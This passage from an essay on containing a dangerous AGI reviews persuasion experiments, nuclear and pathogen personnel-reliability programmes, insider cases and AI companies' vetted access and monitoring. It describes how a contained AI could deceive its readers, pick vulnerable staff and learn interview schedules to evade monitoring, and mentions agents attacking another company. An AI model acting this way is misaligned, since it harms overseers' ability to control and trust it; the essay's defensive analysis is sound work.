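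Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions with right answers so that they could test both truthful and deceptive persuasion. They gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The researchers also paid the human persuaders for success.

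| Who chatted with the quiz taker | Correct answers when steered to the right answer | Correct answers when steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

Claude persuaded people more often than the humans did, both toward correct answers and toward wrong ones, and its lead was larger for wrong answers. A second model, DeepSeek v3, persuaded people about as often as the humans did overall, but it too was more persuasive than they were when arguing for wrong answers. The laboratory's chemists want the benefit in the middle column without the harm in the last one. In this quiz the same system produced both, and the quiz takers could use only their own knowledge to tell which they were getting.

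### What shorter answers would prevent

The laboratory can limit the length of its system's answers. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a similar restriction by holding an AI to roughly the speed and message length of the debaters. The difference below is in points on the 100-point scale.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average delay before replying | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
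| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

The restricted AI did about as well as the coached debaters. The researchers think the unrestricted AI did better because it could fit more factual claims into a conversation, about 37 compared with 12 under the restriction. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much people changed their views. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the claims changed people's views. The restriction also changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

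This supports output restriction, but it only brings the system down to the level of a very good human persuader. Messages of 55 words still moved people by several points. To leave no room for persuasion, the laboratory would have to set limits far below those tested, such as allowing only the name of a molecule, which contains no argument. It should also have software cut off long answers, because the models followed the researchers' target lengths only loosely.

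The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when their partner was giving them false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A chemist would recognise many errors about chemistry but may do no better than these volunteers on a question about network security.

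Forbidding conversation would reduce persuasion only somewhat. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Two of the models wrote 200-word messages that people could read but not reply to. These messages moved opinion by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation.

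The same experiments bear on the advice to hide staff members' personal details from the system. Giving some models information about the person they were talking to, including the person's age, party and explanation of their view, increased the persuasive effect by an average of less than half a point. Hiding such facts may therefore protect the ten readers very little. But a system that has worked with a chemist for six months would know other kinds of things about her, such as what she does when she is tired, and a single conversation can't show how useful that knowledge would be.

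Training made a larger difference. The researchers built a second model to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the first model generated at least 12 replies and the second chose among them. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of the much larger GPT-4o. A laboratory could do something similar by accident if it trained its system on the approval of the people who read its answers, as happens when the operator in the sealed room types in the reward.

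### How long persuasion lasts

If people soon return to their old opinions, the laboratory can protect itself by making its readers wait before they take positions of power. The earliest result looked encouraging. The *GPT-4o System Card* reports a remaining effect of 0.8% a week after the conversations in OpenAI's 2024 test. But that test asked about hypothetical party preferences, which people may hold more firmly than a view on a policy they have seldom thought about.

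The later trials found more lasting effects. Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 people rated the same British policies again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned this follow-up in advance. They found no lasting effect on donations when they offered people another £1 about four and a half months later.

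So most of the effect fades within a year, which supports a waiting period, but it doesn't seem to fade at a steady rate. If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months. The 2026 experiments found that about 14% remained. The 40% and 14% figures come from different models and different people, so they can't give a precise curve, but they suggest that the effect drops quickly at first and that some of it lasts. A second year of waiting might achieve much less than the first few months.

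An average of 1.9 points could also mean either that everyone kept a shift of about 2 points, which hardly matters, or that one person in twenty kept a shift of 38 points while the rest went back to where they started. The second case would be much worse for a laboratory that needs every one of its managers to be reliable. The follow-up interviews proposed for the ten readers should therefore look at each person separately.

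The readers would also have far more than one conversation. Twenty conversations would move someone by 38 points if each had a lasting effect of 1.9 points and these simply added up, but the total would probably be smaller, since the system would run out of new arguments and people might become wary. However, the chemists would read its answers every working day, so even an effect that fades within weeks might be renewed before it could fade. Their waiting period would start only after they stopped reading.

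### Who resists, and whether preparation helps

Access screening would be much easier if psychologists could identify people who are hard to persuade, but these trials offer only hints. In the 2026 experiments, the AI was more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of 49 subgroups, so its lead does not depend on one kind of listener. Screeners, however, need to know whom the AI persuades least, and this result doesn't show that, because the AI could outperform human persuaders even in a group that is very hard for anyone to persuade.

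People varied a lot in the quiz run by Liu and colleagues. Some went along with Claude on one question in ten and others on all of them. Part of this variation was luck, because each person answered only ten questions. If everybody had the same 67.5% chance of going along with Claude on each question, their scores would still have a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average) of about 15 points. The actual standard deviation was 20 points, so some people probably were harder to sway than others. To select such people as readers, the laboratory would need a way to identify them in advance.

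The box games give some reason to doubt that confident gatekeepers are safer. datawitch was sure of winning and lost. Yudkowsky's first two gatekeepers couldn't imagine what would persuade them, and both released him. His three later gatekeepers seemed merely curious, and two of them held out. But the later games also had larger stakes, so we can't tell whether being less certain helped. Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to commit beforehand to keeping the AI in, whatever happens during the game. A laboratory would want a similar promise from its chemists, who could keep it without having to win the argument.

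A general warning seems to offer weak protection. Liu and colleagues told their quiz takers that their partner might be an AI and that its help "may or may not be helpful". Claude still lowered their accuracy by 15 percentage points when it argued for wrong answers. The study had no group without a warning, so the warning may have prevented a larger drop. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

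Catching the system in a lie may work better. Claude began the quiz about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, but lost about one point of that lead with every question. The decline came mainly when it argued for wrong answers. Its success with right answers did not fall significantly, so the quiz takers seem to have become harder to fool without rejecting good advice. After questions on which people stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer despite Claude's efforts, the share of the time they went along with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Some of this drop may be because naturally sceptical people were more likely to resist Claude in the first place. But people who resisted a human persuader in the same way went along about as often afterwards as before, so scepticism is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

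This gives some support to the drills that Babcock and colleagues proposed. The laboratory could have its readers work with an AI that gives them wrong answers on purpose, and tell them afterwards which were wrong. The quiz lasted only ten questions, so it can't show whether the wariness would last until the next day, let alone for the years a reader might work with the system. Readers might need regular practice to stay wary.

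It would also be a mistake to rely on readers learning to detect lies from their experience with the system. Claude argued for wrong answers on about half of the questions, so people had many chances to notice. A contained system that lied once in 5,000 answers would give its readers almost no chance to notice, and they would learn from the other 4,999 to trust it.

### From paid volunteers to the ten readers

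The people in these trials had signed up for paid online studies, and most knew little about the subject and did not know each other. The ten readers would know much more about their work than a volunteer knows about British policy, and they would have a strong reason to be careful. But they would also have seen the system be right about chemistry for months, while a volunteer has no such reason to trust a stranger on a screen. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasion may work differently between people who already know each other, which they did not test. It is hard to say which of these differences would matter more.

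How much an average shift matters depends on where someone starts. Suppose a manager would connect the system to the internet only if she rated the case for it above 50 out of 100. A conversation that raised her rating by 14 points would take her past 50 if she started at 45, but not if she started at 5. One conversation with a present-day AI would then be dangerous mainly when the person was already close to agreeing, and the laboratory could try to keep such people away from the decision. But the trials did not test whether people strongly committed to a rule would break it, so the 14-point shift may not apply to them.

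In the policy conversations, the researchers also chose the issue, the side and the person, and the AI had only fifteen minutes and no goal of escaping. A contained system that wanted its freedom could pick the most promising of the ten readers, wait until that person was having a bad week, and ask for something much smaller than release. It might never argue for its release, in which case its persuasion would not show up in the results of a box game or an opinion survey.

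## The record of nuclear, biological and intelligence programmes

The persuasion trials followed people for one conversation and, at most, a questionnaire some months later. Other institutions have spent decades monitoring employees who handle plutonium, anthrax or state secrets, and containment proposals borrow freely from them. Turchin, for example, models containment on a nuclear power plant, including its concrete shell and 30-kilometre exclusion zone, which he regards as weaker defences for use after the reaction has run away. He also warns that mechanisms for correcting errors create errors of their own, and the older programmes have had many such errors.

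### Who may touch a nuclear weapon

The closest existing model for the laboratory's plan is the Human Reliability Program of the US Department of Energy, which builds and maintains American nuclear weapons. The department created the programme in 2004 by merging two earlier ones, one for jobs critical to national security and one for people who work directly on nuclear explosives.

The current rules, *Human Reliability Program* in the Code of Federal Regulations, cover people who have access to the most sensitive quantities of nuclear material, who guard or transport it, or who work on nuclear explosives. They also cover people who merely know the weak points of the systems that protect such cargo on the road. Managers can nominate other jobs for the program, but they must first check whether a barrier or some other control would make that unnecessary, and use it if practicable. An AI laboratory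 could copy this rule directly to reduce the number of people it has to screen and monitor.

Everyone in the programme needs a high-level security clearance, but a clearance is not enough. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2017), a proposal to revise the rules, explains that officials deciding on a clearance are not allowed to consider what the person's job requires. Someone cleared to read secret documents could therefore still be unfit to work near a warhead. Under the reliability rules, any doubt counts against the employee.

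Certification lasts at most twelve months. Each year the employee's supervisor reviews their conduct, a doctor and a psychologist assess them, a security specialist reads their file, and a manager weighs the results together with drug and alcohol tests. The doctor and psychologist must have a description of the job before they start. New candidates take a written psychological test, which is repeated every third year. They also have an interview, repeated every year, in which the psychologist can follow up anything that seems odd. Anyone off sick for five days in a row has to see medical staff before returning to normal duties.

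Employees take unannounced drug tests at least once a year. Failing to appear within two hours counts as refusing the test, and the employee is immediately removed from duty. An employee with a breath alcohol reading of 0.02% is sent home for 24 hours. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible. Some jobs also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph.

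Between these yearly checks, the programme relies on employees to report on themselves and each other. They must report any condition they have that needs medication, and any behaviour in a certified colleague that might make that colleague unreliable. The rules list thirteen kinds of concern for supervisors to look for, including arrests, repeated money trouble, deceit, hostility, moodiness and "inability to deal with stress".

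A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable must stop them working at once, bar them from the material even with an escort, and tell management within 24 hours. This removal is a precaution and doesn't by itself reduce the employee's pay. The employee gets written notice within five business days. A manager then investigates and either reinstates the person or sends a written case to their superiors. Only the senior federal manager at the site can revoke the certification, and must give reasons and explain how to seek a review.

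That separation would help the laboratory with its dissenting chemist. Her managers could take her off the system for a fortnight without claiming that it had manipulated her, and she'd have less reason to hide her doubts if she could admit them without losing her job. But nothing on the list of thirteen quite describes her, because she has changed her mind but has no problems with drink, debt or manners.

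### Steroids and missing lists

The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program is fairly small. The department's *Human Reliability Program*, a table of paperwork estimates, put the number of people completing the certification form at 9,455 in the 2012 fiscal year. Its later *Supporting Statement for the Human Reliability Program* gives 41,321 "respondents", but that counts about four forms per person, so the actual number is around 10,300 contractor staff. Federal employees make up another 5–10% of participants, for a total of roughly 11,000.

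How many people lose their certification is harder to say, and at one site nobody could have said. Inspectors looked at the guards of Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegations of Mismanagement of the Human Reliability Program* (2017). None of the parties running the programme there kept a complete list of removals, and employees' own files left out some removals and the detailed reasons for them. A reviewer could not easily have noticed that the same guard kept having the same trouble. Two people also carried on with sensitive duties for up to six days after an official had decided to remove them, because his signed letter took that long to reach the contractor who had to pass it on. (Staff now carry the letters by hand.)

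The Pentagon gave Congress figures for the military's separate programme for people who handle nuclear weapons. In the mid-1970s the programme covered about 120,000 people and removed about 5,000 of them a year, most often for drug abuse. At that rate, about 4% a year, a laboratory with ten readers would remove one every two and a half years. The removals show that such a programme finds many people who are unreliable in ordinary ways. They are little evidence of how well it finds saboteurs or spies, since there were presumably very few to find.

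The tests can miss even ordinary unreliability. *Management Controls over Selected Aspects of the Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program* (2009), by the department's Office of Inspector General, described certified guards at Oak Ridge who had used anabolic steroids, which can make people aggressive. The drug tests didn't cover steroids. Anonymous sources and other police work uncovered the case, and six guards faced action. Three years earlier the same office had criticised the narrow range of the tests, and the department had commissioned a study, which concluded that testing for more drugs wasn't warranted.

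The audit also found that sites interpreted the same rules differently. Employees at Lawrence Livermore who didn't work on explosives could drink until four hours before a shift, while several other sites set no number of hours for anyone. The Pantex weapons plant certified the managers who ran the programme, but the Nevada Test Site did not. If the laboratory followed Nevada's practice, it would monitor the six chemists but not the two managers who can release the system.

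Later reviews found further gaps. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the department's wider programme against insiders had no dedicated funding at the contractor-run sites that make and study nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Implementation and Administration of the Human Reliability Program* (2024), an audit of the Savannah River Site, is not public because it contains sensitive nuclear information. But the office published its recommendations, which include looking for gaps in access controls and reviewing the logs of exceptions every month.

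The rules may not last either. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), issued in May, would have made the Human Reliability Program's regulation expire after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The department withdrew that rule in July after objections, but according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a companion proposal with the same aim remains. In June, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed less frequent random drug testing for most employees of civilian nuclear plants. Either change might be sensible, since some old rules achieve nothing. But a laboratory that plans to monitor people for twenty years should expect someone to question the need for it long before the twenty years are over.

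### Pathogen laboratories and continuous vetting

American laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens follow a much looser version. The FBI must check people against its databases before they may handle "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government lists as capable of severe harm. It looks for fixed grounds for refusal, such as a serious criminal conviction or illegal drug use, and repeats the check every three years.

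Rules published in 2012 added a judgment of character for people with access to a shorter list of agents, called Tier 1, which includes anthrax and Ebola. The institution must assess each person's suitability before giving access and keep assessing it afterwards. It must also set up ways for staff to report themselves and each other, and provide an occupational health programme. Unlike the Human Reliability Program, the rules let each institution decide how to judge suitability, so a university can comply without a yearly psychological interview.

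Some of this restraint was deliberate. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against a national reliability programme for such scientists because it found too little evidence that these programmes reduce the danger from insiders to justify the burden on research. The laboratory would have to make the same judgment about its chemists.

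The main change for people with security clearances has been the move from periodic to continuous checks. The US government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten, so problems could go unnoticed for years. Under continuous vetting, computers check criminal, financial and other records all the time and alert an investigator when they find a possible problem. By October 2021 the Department of Defense had enrolled its whole cleared workforce, about 3.6 million people.

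This finds an arrest or a bankruptcy much sooner, but it can only find things that leave a record. Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard, shared classified documents in an online chat group until his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that several people in his unit had noticed him looking at intelligence he had no need to see, and had not fully reported it. No database held that information.

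### Snowden, the anthrax letters and SARS

Three well-known failures allow a comparison of how long discovery took.

| Case | Start | Discovery | Time between |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Snowden | Bulk copying, July 2012 | First article, 5 June 2013 | About 11 months |
| Anthrax letters | First postmark, 18 September 2001 | Officials name Ivins, 6 August 2008 | Almost 7 years |
| SARS, Singapore | Illness, 26 August 2003 | Positive test, 8 September 2003 | 13 days |
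| SARS, Taiwan | Fever, 10 December 2003 | Confirmation, 17 December 2003 | 7 days |
| SARS, Beijing | Illness, 25 March 2004 | Announcement, 22 April 2004 | 4 weeks |

Edward Snowden had a Top Secret clearance, which investigators had reviewed in 2011. He had already left the country when newspapers published the first of the documents. The starting date in the table comes from a 2016 House Intelligence Committee report.

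Snowden says he acted because the public had a right to know how far the surveillance went. The committee called him a disgruntled employee who had quarrelled with his managers, but there's no good evidence that he had the debts or secret vices that screeners traditionally look for. He is a fairly good stand-in for the persuaded chemist because he broke the rules out of a conviction he could defend in public. In 2015 a federal appeals court supported an important part of his case when it held that the bulk collection of telephone records, which he had revealed, was unlawful. But a laboratory whose safety depends on nobody acting alone on such a conviction is no safer if the conviction turns out to be partly right.

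The anthrax case is less clear. Letters containing anthrax spores killed five people and sickened seventeen others in the autumn of 2001. The FBI eventually identified Bruce Ivins as its suspect. He had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland for over twenty years and had helped the FBI with the investigation. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A week later the Department of Justice announced that he alone had sent the letters.

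No court ever tested that claim. The prosecutors relied partly on genetic evidence that the spores came from a flask in Ivins's care, to which other people also had access. In 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the science was consistent with that origin but could not establish it by itself. The Department of Justice also pointed to other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours alone in the laboratory shortly before each mailing. Some of his colleagues still doubt that he did it.

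If he was guilty, the screening failed badly. A panel of specialists who read his psychiatric records reported in 2011 that his history should have kept him from such work, and that the Army could have learned of it by following up. Yet he kept his access for years after the attacks, even under the stricter rules they prompted. If he was innocent, investigators drove the wrong man to despair, and the real sender has gone uncaught for 25 years. They had already pursued the scientist Steven Hatfill, whom the Attorney General publicly called a "person of interest" in 2002. The government later cleared Hatfill and agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million.

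After the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a severe lung disease that spread around the world, researchers accidentally caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. A student in Singapore was working on a different virus and did not know that his samples contained the SARS virus. A scientist in Taiwan flew to a conference in Singapore before he fell ill. Neither infected anyone else.

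The Beijing outbreak spread further. A student at the National Institute of Virology fell ill in March 2004 and travelled by train between Beijing and her home province of Anhui. Her mother caught the disease while looking after her and died. A nurse who had treated the student also caught it and infected five more people. A second researcher from the institute was also infected, bringing the total to nine cases. Officials put nearly a thousand people under observation, and the outbreak ended within weeks. Investigators later concluded that two other staff members had probably caught the virus in February without anybody noticing.

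Doctors took four weeks to recognise the disease, even though hospitals across China had been dreading it for a year and the patient worked at an institute that studied it. Once they recognised it, they could trace the infection back through the nurse to the student and forward to everyone else.

### Twenty-one days

Ebola contact tracing is the best example of this kind of follow-up. Health workers list each patient's contacts and check them daily for fever and other symptoms until 21 days after their last contact with the patient. They isolate and test anyone who falls ill, and if the test is positive, they list that person's contacts too. Anyone still well after 21 days can return to normal life.

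Craig Spencer, a doctor who had treated Ebola patients in Guinea, returned to New York on 17 October 2014 and took his temperature twice a day. On 23 October he reported a fever and went into isolation. Tests confirmed Ebola. He recovered, and nobody caught it from him. That winter, American health departments monitored more than 10,000 travellers from the affected countries.

The method works because symptoms nearly always appear within 21 days if they appear at all, a blood test can confirm the infection, and people don't pass the virus on until they have symptoms. A daily check therefore usually finds a patient before they have infected many others.

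These facts are all approximate. World Health Organization researchers estimated in 2014 that about 95% of patients fell ill within 21 days of exposure, and the blood test can miss an infection in the first three days of illness. A few survivors carry the virus for years, and an outbreak in Guinea in 2021 probably began with somebody infected at least five years earlier. Even so, 21 days without symptoms is good evidence that a contact is not infected. For example, if a contact has a 10% chance of being infected and 95% of infected people show symptoms within 21 days, then 21 days without symptoms lowers that chance to about 0.6%.

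The laboratory has no such figure for how long an argument takes to show its effects. Suppose again that a reader has a 10% chance of having come under the system's influence, and that only 30% of influenced readers would show any sign in the first year. A year without signs then lowers the chance only to about 7%. The main difficulty is that the 30% is invented. Health workers got their figure from thousands of patients whose infections they could confirm. Nobody can confirm that an argument has misled someone the way a test confirms a virus, so nobody can measure how long the effects take to appear.

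Some effects may also not appear until there is an opportunity. The chemist might hold a mistaken belief about safeguards for six years without causing harm, until she joins the committee that sets them. Unlike Ebola, an argument spreads easily from people who seem healthy, so she can pass the belief on from the first evening.

### What the laboratory can borrow

Of the safeguards used in these programmes, shared control carries over best to containing an AGI. The American military doesn't let anyone work alone on a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must be able to tell when the other does something wrong. After Snowden's disclosures, the National Security Agency announced a similar two-person rule for its system administrators. The laboratory can use the rule unchanged for physical acts such as connecting a cable, which any second person can recognise. The rule works less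 well for reading the AGI's answers, because the same argument may convince both readers.

Reports from colleagues have a better record than machines and questionnaires, at least when someone takes them seriously. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba out of sympathy for its cause from 1985 until her arrest in September 2001. In 1996 a colleague told a security officer, on little more than a gut feeling, that she might be under Cuban influence. The officer interviewed her, but she admitted nothing and spied for five more years. The colleague had noticed something no test had found, but the officer had no way to confirm it. This problem may be worse in the laboratory, because the colleagues best placed to notice a change in the chemist read the same answers she does, and might think she had come to the right view.

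Periodic renewal is cheap and easy to copy. Under the nuclear rules, a supervisor must remove anyone who does not obtain recertification, so access ends unless somebody renews it. A busy laboratory will forget some reviews, but under this rule the chemist concerned loses access for a few days rather than keeping it for years without review. Somebody should also keep the list that was missing at Oak Ridge.

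Nuclear and biological programmes assume that the hazard does not respond to its guards, which cannot be assumed of a dangerous AGI. Plutonium cannot exploit a drug test that leaves out steroids. A virus can evolve, but the SARS virus did not choose to infect a student because she was about to take a train. Guards in these programmes can therefore find a weakness, fix it, and expect the repair to hold until somebody gets careless.

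Foreign intelligence services study their targets' guards, so they probably give a better idea of what the laboratory would face. Montes spied for sixteen years with Cuban help. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow, began in 1979 and was not caught until 2001, partly because he worked in counterintelligence and could check whether his colleagues suspected him. An AGI that wanted to influence its readers unnoticed would have the same reason to find out when the interviews take place and what the interviewers ask, which the chemists it talks to every day already know.

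## How AI companies restrict and monitor access now

The largest AI companies already screen and monitor people, mainly to stop customers from using AI to break into computers. Their best models can find unknown flaws in software and write programs that exploit them, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each restricted the most dangerous functions of a new model to users they had approved, an arrangement called vetted access. Vetted access resembles the laboratory's access screening, except that the approved users work for hundreds of outside organisations.

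### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic releases the same model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is mainly for approved users. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), filters in Fable block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and an older model answers those requests instead. Fable has no comparable limit on length or form, so a user who keeps to permitted subjects can talk to it at length.

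The filters also block harmless requests. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which would suggest that more than half of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were harmless. The laboratory should expect a similar problem if it filters by subject, since many of its chemists' ordinary questions are about poisons.

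When Project Glasswing began in April 2026, Anthropic gave only about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview. It announced about 150 more partners in June, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That month it also released Fable 5, the first Mythos-level model for the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The timeline in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that Mythos 5 then became unavailable, and that some American organisations regained access when the US government lifted export controls. In September, eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) still described Mythos as limited to certain US organisations.

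In October, Anthropic opened applications for Mythos to security teams generally, and even to individuals with a paid subscription. A month later it let large business customers use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the verification programme. Within about seven months, access had spread from 50 chosen partners to freelance bug hunters who could prove their identity and justify their need for access. There are sound arguments for this, because defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. But a laboratory that starts by letting only ten people read an AGI's outputs should expect proposals to admit more fairly soon.

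OpenAI offers GPT-6 Astra under one name but applies different safeguards depending on whether the user has been approved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported in September that a limited set of organisations would get it first and paying customers within days. Ordinary customers therefore use Astra too, but it refuses more of their requests than those of approved users.

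OpenAI's approved users belong to a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders and Daybreak Red as the tier for people who test exploits and look for new flaws. When OpenAI announced Astra, it said a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first and Blue users would follow. Blue users were still waiting in late November. OpenAI then offered reduced refusals on Astra only to Red users, and applied the same rule to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

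Even so, OpenAI wants the programme to be large. Mboizi (2026), in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands*, reports that the company will spend a billion dollars on subsidised access and support, with priority for defenders who have little money, such as water companies and local governments. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's view that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but the laboratory's plan depends on central decisions of that kind.

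Google released Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September to members of its Fairwind programme. ENTER.CO's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Fairwind had more than 650 member organisations, including governments, technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Google planned to use what it learned from these testers to strengthen the safeguards, then sell Argon to developers, businesses and consumers. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* adds that Google gave no date for the sale. Google restricted access as a stage in a product launch, whereas a laboratory with a dangerous AGI has to be ready to contain it for as long as it remains dangerous.

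### What users have to show

Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers, with different requirements for each.

| Tier | Who may apply | Maximum number of users | Examples of what Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Proof of identity and a description of the security work |
| Red Team Access | Organisations that test systems by attacking them | 75 | Background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of skill |
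| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | The same security controls and more, with a review in collaboration with the US government |

Individuals applying for Defense Access must show an identity document and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. For Red Team Access, a company's own testing team might submit professional certificates or a redacted report of an earlier test. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. The background check is the part of the process closest to the laboratory's screening, and Anthropic relies largely on the employer's statement that it has such checks in place.

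An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists the risk that, after approval, someone could divert the model's abilities to another purpose or compel an organisation to provide access. Anthropic takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An honest reader of an AGI's outputs may still have an employer or government that can demand what she knows, and a check on her character would not reveal this.

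Individuals applying to OpenAI must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Existing users had to do this by 1 October to keep their access. Only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red, and they need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for this work. Even approved users have the ordinary safeguards until somebody turns Daybreak on, which makes the model refuse less. The laboratory could easily copy this, because a chemist who needs a long explanation once a month should not receive long answers every day merely because she has permission.

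Google requires Fairwind members to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods. Members may share Argon only with their internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system).

These requirements give the companies a reasonable chance of keeping out thieves and impostors, but like other background checks, they don't identify people whom a machine could persuade. A certified penetration tester's experience with hostile people might make her more suspicious than most, but that isn't why the companies grant her access.

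Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it may remove an organisation that serves clients without permission. In its developer console, an organisation that exceeds the limit for either of the two higher tiers loses access in every workspace until it is back within that limit. Like the yearly recertification of nuclear workers, this rule defaults to the safe outcome if an administrator is careless.

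Anthropic also limits who sees a model's output beyond its approved users, though for a different reason. In what it calls a managed service, approved staff use the model to do security work for a client. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output, and receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This resembles the earlier idea of publishing test results while withholding the system's explanations. But a reviewer who checks a report for dangerous code may be convinced by a bad argument in it and let that through.

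These limits also change over time. In October, Anthropic was not yet reviewing applications for products that run the model in the background for customers. By early December, it was accepting applications for defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor read its raw output. It still did not accept products that let customers write to the model themselves.

### The companies' own staff

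A company's researchers work with a model before any customer does, and they can access its weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should withstand the most determined operations by the most capable states. They urged companies to keep copies of the weights in few places, let fewer people access them, and set up programmes to guard against insider threats.

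Later work has mostly extended this scale. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended RAND's second, third or fourth level, depending on what a model could do. The SL5 Task Force began to work out what the fifth level would require in practice. Anthropic described its own measures in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. At the time, Anthropic did not claim that its standard would withstand sophisticated insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Such insiders correspond to the laboratory's engineers and managers.

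Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave its secure systems. This protects a model's weights well because they take up so much space, but it does almost nothing to stop the model's ideas from getting out. If the weights fill a terabyte and a thief can send out one megabyte per second without setting off an alarm, copying them would take more than eleven days. A thousand-word argument takes up about six kilobytes, so sending it at the same rate would take less than a hundredth of a second.

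OpenAI has restricted what its employees can learn from each other. The *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* (2025) that only staff admitted to certain projects could discuss them in shared offices. The company also kept some technology on offline computers and controlled entry to rooms with fingerprint scans. It adopted these measures to protect trade secrets, but they would also reduce the number of people in the laboratory exposed to an AGI's outputs.

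Companies restrict internal use less often, partly because their staff need the models for their work. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks. It used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen its alignment training. Smaller work then resumed under stricter controls, but OpenAI delayed the largest run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments in early September.

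The pause shows that a company can stop valuable work at short notice, at least for a few weeks. But it followed an obvious incident, an attack on someone else's computers. If the laboratory's system had only made two managers too trusting, nobody would have had such an obvious reason to stop.

### What the monitors look for

According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps users' messages to its Mythos-class models and the models' replies for 30 days. Some business customers have exemptions. Automated systems search these records for patterns that no single message would reveal, such as hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, sent in the hope that one will work, or a spying campaign spread over many innocent-looking questions.

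Anthropic's employees cannot read conversations by default. When the software flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic keeps the log to protect customers' privacy, but the laboratory could use a similar one for its register of exposed people.

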